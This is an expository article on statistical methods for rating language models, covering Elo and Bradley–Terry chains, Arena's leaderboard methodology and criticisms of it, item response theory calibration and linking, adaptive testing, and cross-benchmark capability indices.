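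If two other models divide the gap into three steps of 400 points, the evaluator can spend about 167 comparisons on each step. The standard error of each step is then about 47 points. Independent errors add as squares, so the error of the whole chain is 47 × √3, or about 81 points. More generally, with k equal steps and N comparisons in total, the standard error in natural units is

k / √(N × p(1 − p))

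where p is the stronger model's chance of winning at each step. Multiplying by 174 converts it to Elo points.

| Steps | Gap per step | Comparisons per step | Standard error of the 1,200-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 500 | 246 |
| 2 | 600 | 250 | 90 |
| 3 | 400 | 167 | 81 |
| 4 | 300 | 125 | 87 |
| 6 | 200 | 83 | 109 |
| 12 | 100 | 42 | 194 |

If a chain linking two distant models has too few steps, each comparison is too lopsided to be informative, but if it has too many, each link has few comparisons and the errors add up. For a fixed number of comparisons, the best step is about 417 points, which is far wider than the gaps between most neighbors on a leaderboard. A chain running only through near neighbors is therefore a poor way to compare distant models, although a leaderboard still needs to compare close pairs to rank them. A real pool usually offers many routes between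 two models, and a joint fit combines them. Combining two independent and equally precise routes halves the variance.

Errors from misfit are more troublesome than errors from chance because they may not cancel out. For example, a chain might start with one model and add 12 more, each about 100 points stronger than the one before and compared with it 500 times. The standard error from chance would be 16 points for each link and 56 points for the whole chain. If each link also overstated the newer model's lead by 10 points, nobody would notice in a single link, because the standard error is larger, but the overstatement would add up to 120 points over the chain. More comparisons would reduce the standard error but not the overstatement.

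The errors could have the same sign if part of each new model's lead comes from a trait that helps it mainly against its predecessor. The earlier example of soft intransitivity is an extreme case: the chain put A 141 points above C, but their direct results gave a lead of only 35. An evaluator can check for this by directly comparing models two or three steps apart and seeing whether the result matches the sum of the leads along the chain. Fixed test questions can also connect old and new models without a chain of opponents.

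### How Arena handles a changing pool

Newly released models have few votes, and retired ones can't collect any more. In July 2025, Arena began to compensate by giving less weight to votes on pairs of models that appear often. If one pair has 4,000 votes and another has 400, each vote on the second pair counts ten times as much, so the two pairs have equal influence on the fit. This weighting makes ratings depend more heavily on the smaller groups of votes, and Arena reported wider confidence intervals and more ties as a result.

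The weights matter most when the Bradley–Terry model fits badly, because the ratings then depend on how often each pair is compared. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), states that its scores remain unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities. That claim is too strong for a pool with retirements, because no weight can make up for a pair with no votes. The 427 models on the text leaderboard make 90,951 pairs, and a model that left before another arrived was never compared with it.

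Other rating systems might handle uneven data better. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that fitted several systems to part of each of two sets of votes, then checked how well the resulting rankings matched the remaining votes. Glicko, an extension of Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, tended to give the most consistent results, especially when some models had many more comparisons than others. Arena's Bradley–Terry system could also be accurate, but only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. This supports some correction for uneven numbers of comparisons, although it doesn't show how well Arena's weights work.

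#### Keeping the results of retired models

In August 2025, the vote totals on the site rose because Arena started counting comparisons with models that no longer appear on the leaderboard. The ratings didn't change, because they had always been calculated using those comparisons. Keeping them makes sense because when two current models have both been compared with a retired one, those results help to compare the two. Deleting those comparisons would make every rating less certain and remove links between old and new models.

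Old results reflect the prompts and voters of their time. A model that retired in 2023 was rated when about three quarters of the prompts were in English. The fit treats those votes as equivalent to votes from 2026, and the pair weights don't correct for their age.

#### Adding a new source of votes

The largest recent change is in the source of the votes. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its direct chats, where a user talks to one chosen model, into comparisons between two random models. Votes from these comparisons began to count toward the leaderboards on May 12, and Arena planned to add the earlier ones, from March to May, over the following month. It warned that scores might shift slightly.

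Arena found two biases in the new votes. Users favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company had made the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena therefore added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula on four of its leaderboards. The fit estimates how much each bias raises a model's chance of winning, so that this effect isn't counted as part of the model's strength.

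The terms don't correct for everything that changed. Prompts in the new comparisons tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. The new votes also contain no ties, because Arena leaves out comparisons that the user skips. Suppose one model wins 50% of its comparisons with another, loses 30% and ties the rest. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 60% and a lead of 70 Elo points. Without the ties, the win rate is 62.5% and the lead is 89 points. If voters would otherwise have called some of the skipped comparisons ties, leaving them out would by itself widen the gaps between models.

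### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

In 2025, Singh and colleagues published the most detailed outside criticism of Arena's methods, arguing that withdrawn models, unequal sampling and private testing had all distorted the leaderboard. They analyzed two million comparisons covering 243 models, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena, and they disclosed this in the paper.

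#### Withdrawn models

Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that almost never appeared in comparisons any more. This affected fairly similar shares of each group: 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. The lack of notice made it harder to tell which ratings were still current.

To show how withdrawal could change a ranking, Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of tasks. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. Most of the first 1,000 comparisons used the first kind of task, and most of the next 1,000 used the second. If D was withdrawn halfway through, its rating was based mostly on the tasks where it usually lost to B. The four models then ranked in a different order than when D stayed. Withdrawal would have this effect whenever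 the mix of tasks changes and models differ this much between tasks, but the researchers chose the win rates, so the simulation doesn't measure how large the effect is on Arena.

A second simulation gave seven models fixed true ratings from 1000 to 1450 and generated 2,000 comparisons. The fit recovered the correct order when every pair could be compared, but put four of the seven models in the wrong places when only some pairs could. Singh and colleagues warned that retirements could break up Arena's graph in the same way. They didn't show that this had happened, and it seems unlikely, because Arena keeps old results and new models are usually compared with many existing ones.

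#### Unequal sampling

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies' models appeared much more often than others. The highest daily share of comparisons for any Google or OpenAI model was 34%, compared with 3.3% for any model from the startup Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Its 2026 policy describes sampling as typically uniform, with more comparisons for new and leading models.

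Much of the dispute over how much of the data went to open models was about how to define "open". Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave its own as 40.9%. In the paper, fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and open-weight models another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

More comparisons make a model's rating more precise, but they also give its developer more of the prompts that Arena's users write. To test whether training on such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. On Arena-Hard, the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% when it made up 30% of the training mix and 49.9% at 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, fell slightly. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model as judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.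 The objection is fair, since the gain could be a different size with human voters. But Arena-Hard's prompts came from Arena, and the gain didn't extend to MMLU, so it's reasonable to think that the training taught the model something specific to Arena's users or to the judge.

#### Private testing

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous names and publish only the one they prefer. Singh and colleagues identified 27 such variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Choosing the variant with the highest score favors one that was lucky in its votes, so its published rating will on average be too high.

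The paper and Arena gave very different estimates of the gain. The paper puts it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena answered that these numbers came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive.

A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for luck alone. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. For the best of 10 to gain 100 points, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, so most of the spread would have to come from real differences between the variants. Choosing a variant that voters really prefer is not a measurement error, and Arena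 considers it a good use of the site. But it favors developers who can test many variants, and the variant that does best on Arena may not be best for other purposes.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four models between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is correct, but a developer who picks the higher score still benefits from the noise. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, and that gap is less likely to be due to chance alone.

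Arena has since adopted some of the changes that Singh and colleagues proposed. It now keeps a public list of retired models. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. If Arena fits the rating to the old and new votes together, the bias from luck falls by about half once there are as many new votes as old. Using only the new votes would remove the bias immediately, but the rating would be less precise at first. Developers can still test several variants, and Arena shares the results of unreleased models only with their developers. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to limit the number of variants and publish every score.

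### When a few votes decide first place

Even with a fixed pool, the top of a leaderboard can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings to check whether the order had changed. The method might miss a smaller set, but every reversal it reports is real.

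In an older set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing just two (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both of the removed votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th.

Upsets like these affect a rating more than most votes do. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a loss counts against a model roughly in proportion to its predicted chance of winning, which is 0.5 against an equal opponent and about 0.9 against one 400 points weaker. But for a model with 5,000 comparisons, mostly against opponents of fairly similar strength, a single loss lowers the rating by less than 0.2 points, even if it is an upset. Two votes could change the leader only because the top two models were almost exactly tied.

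| Votes or games | Number removed to change the top place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, judged by a model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
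| MT-Bench, judged by a model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. That may help, but MT-Bench also has only six models, which makes a near tie for first place less likely. The basketball result shows that a ranking can be sensitive without careless voting, since NBA games have clear winners.

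These are worst cases, and losing two random votes would almost never change the order. However, leaderboards routinely remove far more votes than that. In July 2025, Arena strengthened two filters. One discards votes on repeated prompts, about 10% of all votes, and the other discards votes on prompts that ask the models to identify themselves, up to 4%. Both filters are reasonable, but a change in either could easily reverse the order of two models that are nearly tied.

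Arena now reports a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank also counts every model whose interval overlaps with its own. On November 22, 2026, the top four scores on the text leaderboard were 1527, 1520, 1512 and 1512. If each had a margin of error of 5 points and all other models were clearly lower, the first model's range would be 1 to 2 and the second's would be 1 to 4. This makes near ties visible, but a model can still lose sole first place when a small share of the votes is removed. Huang and colleagues also tested rankings based on confidence intervals and found this in some of them.

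## Using test questions as the common reference

The models on a leaderboard change, but the text of a test question can stay the same for years. Once an evaluator knows how hard each question is, the questions can replace opponents, and a model's rating depends on which ones it answers correctly. Two models can then have comparable ratings even if they never shared an opponent. The method needs a pass or fail result for each question, so it suits mathematics problems better than the lamia scene.

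### Item response theory

*Item response theory* (IRT) is a family of statistical models that put the ability of test takers and the difficulty of *items*, meaning single questions or tasks, on one scale. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each model m an ability θm and each item i a difficulty bi:

P(m solves i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θm − bi)))

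This is the Bradley–Terry formula with an item as the opponent. The units, called *logits*, are the natural units from earlier, so one logit is about 174 Elo points. A model has a 50% chance of solving an item if its ability equals the item's difficulty, 73% if its ability is one logit higher, and 88% if it is two logits higher.

Some items separate strong models from weak ones better than others do. The two-parameter model therefore gives each item a *discrimination* ai as well:

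P(m solves i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ai(θm − bi)))

A model one logit above an item's difficulty solves it 88% of the time if the discrimination is 2, but only 62% of the time if it is 0.5. If the discrimination is near zero, perhaps because the question is ambiguous, the result gives almost no information about ability. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success for multiple-choice items, since even a weak model can guess correctly.

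At first the evaluator knows neither the models' abilities nor the items' difficulties. To *calibrate* the items, the evaluator has a panel of models answer them all and finds the abilities and difficulties that make the results most probable. The evaluator then keeps the difficulties fixed and estimates only the ability of each new model.

### Why the difficulties should not depend on the panel

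The percentage of models that solve an item depends on which models tried it. Among models with an ability of −1, 73% fail an item with a difficulty of 0, compared with only 27% of models with an ability of 1. If the IRT model fits the data, item difficulties do not depend on which models were used to calibrate them, apart from the scale's origin and unit, a property called *invariance*.

It is easiest to see in the Rasch model. Take two items with difficulties b1 and b2, and count only the models that solve exactly one of them. The chance of solving just the first, divided by the chance of solving just the second, is

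e^(θ − b1) / e^(θ − b2) = e^(b2 − b1)

The ability θ cancels out. If the second item is one logit harder, a model that solves only one of them is 2.7 times as likely to have solved the first as the second, whether the model is weak or strong. A panel of weak models and a panel of strong ones should therefore agree on the gap between the items. They need different amounts of data, though, because only models that solve exactly one of the items help estimate the gap. With difficulties of 0 and 1, a model with an ability of 0 does this 50% of the time, and a model with an ability of 3 only 16% of the time.

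The origin is arbitrary, as it is for Elo ratings. In the two-parameter model, the unit is arbitrary too, since doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged. Evaluators often fix both by giving the panel's abilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Exact invariance would solve several problems with relative ratings. Adding a clone, withdrawing a competitor or comparing some pairs more often would not change a model's score on calibrated items. Two evaluators could calibrate the items on entirely different panels of models and, after agreeing on an origin and unit, get the same item difficulties apart from chance variation.

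In practice, item difficulties are only approximately independent of which models are used to calibrate the test, because one number can't fully describe what a model can do. Suppose one developer's models are a logit better at code than at history, and another's are a logit better at history than at code. Calibrating the test on the first developer's models will make a coding item look two logits easier, relative to a history item, than calibrating it on the second's. Changing the scale's origin or unit can't make the two calibrations agree for every pair of items.

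*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) measures how far real items depart from invariance. Its system, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, uses a panel of nine open models to calibrate items in four categories: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following detailed instructions, and keeping to a correct answer when a user pushes back. The researchers removed each panel model in turn and recalibrated. Depending on the category, the median item shift was 0.08 to 0.12 logits and the 95th percentile was 0.34 to 0.52. The order of the items hardly changed, and the removed model's estimated ability shifted by at most 0.08.

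The items moved 2.5 to 3.6 times as much as they did in data simulated from an exact Rasch model, so chance alone doesn't explain the movement. Errors in individual items mostly averaged out when the researchers estimated a model's ability. But eight of the nine models were the same each time, so replacing a weak panel with a much stronger one would be a harder test.

### Linking two calibrations

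Suppose an evaluator calibrates a test, then two years later calibrates a revised version on a panel of stronger models. Each time, the evaluator sets the panel's average ability to 0. The three items that appear in both versions look easier the second time because the scale is now centered on stronger models.

| Shared item | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Shift | New difficulty if item 3 leaked | Shift |
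|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| Average | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1.3 | 1.3 |

If no items have leaked, every item has moved by the same amount, so the evaluator adds 1 to each ability on the new scale. A new model with an ability of 0.5 on the new scale has 1.5 on the old one.

Suppose item 3 and its answer appeared in the new models' training data, which makes the item look 0.9 logits easier than it should. The average shift becomes 1.3, and every new model is overrated by 0.3 logits, or about 52 Elo points. Even models that never saw the leaked answer are overrated, because the same shift applies to all of them.

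The error is larger if the evaluator also has to estimate the unit. Mean-sigma linking, a simple method, stretches the new scale until the shared items' difficulties have the same spread as before. The leak has reduced the spread of the new difficulties, so this method multiplies every new ability by 1.64 and then adds 2.14. A new model with an ability of 1 gets 3.78 instead of 2.

The median shift, unlike the average, gives the correct answer of 1 here, because two of the three items didn't leak. Using more shared items also helps. With 30 items and one leak of the same size, the average is off by only 0.03. But if leaks made all the shared items 0.3 logits easier, neither remedy would work. The new models would look 0.3 logits better than they are, and the evaluator would need some items that had stayed private to discover the mistake.

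#### A changing test for people

Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, link calibrations on a much larger scale for the Duolingo English Test, a language exam for people. Duolingo keeps adding items, many of which software generates automatically, and refitting all past answers at every update is expensive. The researchers instead calibrate each quarter separately and convert its abilities to a common scale:

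θ(common) = A × θ(quarter) + B

The researchers first fit a provisional link, then drop the worst-fitting tenth of the shared items and refit, up to five times. They then choose A and B so that the shared items' curves, which show the expected score at each ability, match as closely as possible. Large mismatches count less than they would under ordinary least squares, and items with more answers count more.

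The method was tested on four consecutive quarters, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test takers. Its difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data, and the logarithms of its discriminations correlated at 0.991. This is strong evidence that separate calibrations can reproduce a joint one. It doesn't show that the items stayed the same, since the joint fit also assumes that they did. An AI benchmark will rarely have nearly this many test takers, so its links will be less certain.

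### Finding items that behave differently

An item has *differential item functioning* if test takers from two groups have different chances of solving it despite having the same overall ability. Suppose 40 models from one developer and 40 from others do equally well on the rest of a test. If 30 of the first developer's models solve a certain item and only 20 of the others do, the odds of solving it are 3 to 1 for the first group and 1 to 1 for the second, a difference of 1.1 logits. The item may need a skill that the first developer's models have, or those models may have seen the item in training.

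Such a difference can also arise by chance. If the models are independent, its standard error is about 0.48 logits, and roughly 23 of 1,000 fair items would show a difference this large. An evaluator should therefore examine the item, or repeat the check with other models, before removing it. The same check works for *item drift*, a change in an item's difficulty over time, with old and new models as the two groups.

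Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, calibrated items from seven benchmarks with 114 models, then kept that calibration fixed and estimated each model's ability separately for each benchmark section. Reward models, which developers train to score answers, did better than their own average on tests of preference and worse on mathematics and other factual questions. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability.

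Wrong answer keys are a more direct sign of leaked items. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted one curve on which very strong models always match the official answer and another on which they never do. If the second curve fits better, the official answer is probably wrong. Using assessments from several strong models, GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as mislabeled. This figure may be too high because errors shared by strong models would affect both the search and the check.

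One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers. A model is unlikely to match so many wrong labels unless it trained on the benchmark or on similar data. But Land and Bikel point out that we can't tell from the responses alone whether the data leaked by accident or a developer tuned the model too closely to the benchmark.

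Shared items also have to be asked and scored the same way. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) combined MMLU results from two leaderboards. One recorded the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, and the other recorded only whether its answer was right. The paper found systematic shifts in estimated ability between the two procedures. If an evaluator links results across procedures without checking for such shifts, a change in the prompt or scoring could look like progress.

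### How the calibrating models still matter

An item's estimated difficulty is minus infinity if every model in the panel solves it and plus infinity if none does. This is the same problem as the undefeated model, with the item as the loser or winner. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 of their 20,986 items because every generative model gave the same answer, which was usually correct. Some of these items might have distinguished between models in a different panel, so the choice of panel affects which items remain in the test as well as their estimated difficulty.

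Evaluators also have far fewer models than human examiners have test takers. With nine models and one attempt each, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at least 0.67 logits. Wang and colleagues gave each panel model 40 attempts at every item, which could reduce the error to about 0.1 if the Rasch model held exactly. But as Takayama and Shimizu point out, asking the same model again does not create another independent test taker. The extra attempts only give a more precise estimate of how hard the item is for those nine models.

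Adding a close relative of a model already in the panel gives less information about item difficulty than adding an unrelated model. Suppose 100 models form ten families of ten, and results on an item correlate at 0.5 within each family even after allowing for ability. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the effective number of models is 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18. Treating all 100 as independent would make the standard error less than half its true size. If the families differed in size, it would also give the largest family the most weight, so that family's particular strengths and weaknesses would shape the difficulty estimates.

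Land and Bikel reduced this problem by choosing models so that the correlation between any two models' right and wrong answers was below 0.8. The highest was 0.78, so some dependence may remain. But unrelated models of similar ability also tend to solve the same easy items and fail the same hard ones, so a strict limit on correlation could remove useful models.

### Short tests and stronger models

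With calibrated items, an evaluator can give each model a different test and still put the results on one scale. If a model has probability p of solving a Rasch item, the information from that item is p(1 − p), as it is for a comparison between two models, so the most informative item is one the model has an even chance of solving. In an *adaptive test*, the evaluator starts with an item of medium difficulty, updates the estimate of the model's ability after each answer, and picks the next item with a difficulty close to that estimate.

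In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for five benchmarks with results from more than 3,000 models. They used the three-parameter model, calibrated the items on 90% of the models and tested the method on the rest. At each step, their system, ATLAS, picks randomly from the five most informative items left. It uses between 30 and 500 items, stopping within that range once the standard error is low enough. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, it used an average of 41 of 5,600 items, and its ability estimates differed from those based on all items by an average of 0.157.

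That is accurate enough to place a model roughly, but not to rank it among close competitors. If the abilities of 3,000 models follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 0.157 moves a model near the middle by about 190 places. The ranking also depends on how the evaluator scores the items. When Li and colleagues ranked the models by ability instead of plain accuracy, between 23% and 31% of them moved more than ten places. Ten places is a small move in a list that long, and the difference between the two rankings doesn't show which is better.

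Li and colleagues chose test models with about the same range of abilities as the calibration models. They also tested unseen model families and newer models, and found that the item parameters transferred "reasonably well". But a newer model is not always stronger than the best calibration model, and models above that level are the hardest for a short test to measure.

A fixed set of test questions can become worse at distinguishing newer models, partly because of how evaluators select items. Li and colleagues discard items that nearly all models solve, and because they require a minimum amount of variation across models, they also discard items that almost no model solves. If no calibration model can solve 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, a short test drawn from the other 800 can't distinguish a future model that solves 150 of those hard questions from one that solves none. The remaining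 items also become less useful as models improve. A Rasch item with a difficulty of 0 provides less than a fifth as much information about a model with an ability of 3 as about one with an ability of 0.

Wang and colleagues provide some direct evidence from five new models whose families were not in their panel. They compared the ability estimated by a short adaptive test with the estimate from all the calibrated items. For abilities within the panel's range, the two estimates differed by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 logits, depending on the category. Outside that range, they differed by 0.38 to 0.74 logits in three of the four categories. In the fourth, the difference was 0.09, but the only model outside the range was close to its edge.

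### Making harder items when a model is out of range

Wang and colleagues state that the method assumes the panel's abilities cover the range of the models people will test. Even in their small trial, 7 of the 20 combinations of model and category fell outside the panel's range, although the five new models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters and the largest panel model had 72 billion.

In such cases, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation makes new items:

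1. It takes a simple request and adds features that make it harder, such as a length limit or a persuasive objection to the correct answer.
2. It tries the result on the target and learns which requests and features bring the target's pass rate close to 50%.
3. Once it has about 50 such items, every panel model attempts each of them 40 times.
4. The evaluator keeps the panel's abilities fixed, estimates the new items' difficulties from these attempts, and then re-estimates the target's ability.

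For example, Falcon-H1R-7B was far better at refusing harmful requests than any panel model. The panel's abilities in this category ranged from −0.76 to 1.05, while Falcon's estimate was 3.60 from all the original items and 4.91 from the short test. With 47 usable new items, the two estimates were much closer, at 3.28 and 3.12.

The researchers completed this step for six of the seven cases. The two estimates moved closer together in five, but in one of those the gap fell only from 0.57 to 0.54. In the sixth, Falcon on detailed instructions, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.23. Agreement between the estimates is also limited evidence of accuracy, because both use the same new items and would share any error in those items' difficulties.

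The method works only if panel models pass the new items at least occasionally. For an item with a difficulty of 3.28, the Rasch formula predicts that the best panel model would pass about 4 of its 40 attempts and the weakest fewer than one, so the estimated difficulty depends on a handful of passes. If Falcon had been two logits stronger, even the best panel model would more likely than not have failed all 40 attempts at a typical new item. New questions alone can't extend the scale indefinitely, so the panel will eventually need stronger models.

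### Combining many benchmarks into one index

Benchmark publishers often release only a model's total score, without its answers to individual questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore apply the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks. Each model has a capability Cm, and each benchmark has a difficulty Db and a slope αb:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αb(Cm − Db)))

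They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Every model had scores on at least four benchmarks, and this overlap links old models to new ones. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so their predicted WinoGrande scores are 83% and 93%.

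The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The capability scores also predicted the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time people need to do them. For models not used to fit this relationship, the scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length.

A single number predicted most benchmark scores fairly well, but the exceptions differed by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Some Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two developers have different priorities. An index with more coding benchmarks would therefore favor Claude, even if all the scores were correct.

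Duplicate benchmarks cause another problem, much as duplicate models do. If someone splits one benchmark into two similar halves, the fit gives its questions twice the weight, although no model has answered anything new. Ho and colleagues suggest using results for individual questions instead, where they exist. They also think their method probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are, because few models have done well on them yet.

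#### Whether the units are equal

Epoch AI, the research group behind the paper, publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew 90% faster in the two years after April 2024 than it had before. The original paper found a similar change, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, when Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

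A claim about speed also assumes that one unit means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no current measure of AI capability has this property, and using IRT doesn't guarantee it. An evaluator could replace each capability and each difficulty with its exponential and adjust the formula to match. Every predicted score and ranking would stay the same, but steady growth would become exponential growth. So the index is much better evidence about which model is more capable than about how fast progress is speeding up.

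#### Anthropic's use of an index

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure, taken before later stages of training, of how badly a model predicts unseen text. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

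The main drawback of loss is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. A limit on loss alone could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

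These scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. In Anthropic's proposal, Kaplan suggests tracking an index of this kind along with loss, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. He argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse, but would need a weaker product or a false report to get a worse index score.

The two measures have also diverged. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. 机器之心 reports that the Epoch index did not speed up nearly as much. Because of this divergence, nobody can reliably convert a limit on one measure into a limit on the other. The divergence doesn't show which measure better reflects the pace of progress, since neither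 has units of known size.

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's scores. Its version of the index uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the research group. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, and the internal and public results overlap little. The scores are therefore not comparable with Epoch's. For example, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November 2026, and Epoch's public index listed Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, but the 32-point difference doesn't measure the gap between the two models.

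Even within Anthropic's index, test conditions differ between models. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so part of Claude's lead on that scale could come from the setup. Anthropic could estimate how much by also scoring Claude in its public configuration on the same items.

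## What disagreement between models reveals

When two models disagree on a question with only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Any further conclusion depends on the type of question and on how accurate each model is.

### Facts, software and instructions

When two models give different dates for the same treaty, an evaluator who doesn't know the date can send the question to an expert. The evaluator can then accept the answers to other questions when the models agree. This saves work if most errors by the model being evaluated are on questions where the two models disagree.

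If two programs written to the same description return different outputs for the same input, at least one of them has a bug, unless the description allows both outputs. Running the code can often show whether it is correct. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, checked 216 units of code that a model-based system had translated from one database system to another. They ran the units against the original database and showed that 108 were correct, fewer than the system had reported.

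If several strong models agree with each other but all fail the same test, the test may be at fault. Grynets and colleagues, as a rule, examine the measuring instrument before the system. Grading software can also create false disagreements. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) first used a grader that looked for the first letter of an answer, which misjudged wordy models. Correcting this changed Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

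When models disagree about instructions or values, both answers may be acceptable. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who is about to address a company's board and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. If one model writes it and another insists on a warning, the models' instructions may not settle whether obeying the user or protecting the business comes first.

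### When one model is much more accurate

Consider yes-or-no questions and a target that errs at rate t. A *peer*, meaning a panel member that answers the same questions, errs at rate q. If their errors are independent, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement rate = t(1 − q) + q(1 − t)

The table shows what an evaluator would find on 1,000 questions.

| Target errs | Peer errs | Disagreements | Target wrong in these | Target's errors missed |
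|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 420 | 210 (50%) | 90 of 300 |
| 2% | 30% | 308 | 14 (4.5%) | 6 of 20 |
| 2% | 2% | 39 | 20 (50%) | fewer than 1 of 20 |
| 30% | 2% | 308 | 294 (95%) | 6 of 300 |

When the target and its peer each err 30% of the time, half of their disagreements are errors by the target. If the target's error rate falls to 2%, the models still disagree on 31% of questions, but the peer is wrong in more than 95% of those cases. An expert would have to check 22 disagreements to find one error by the target.

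The disagreement rate now mostly reflects the peer's errors. Halving the target's error rate again, to 1%, would lower the disagreement rate only from 30.8% to 30.4%, while cutting the peer's error rate from 30% to 20% would lower it to 21.2%.

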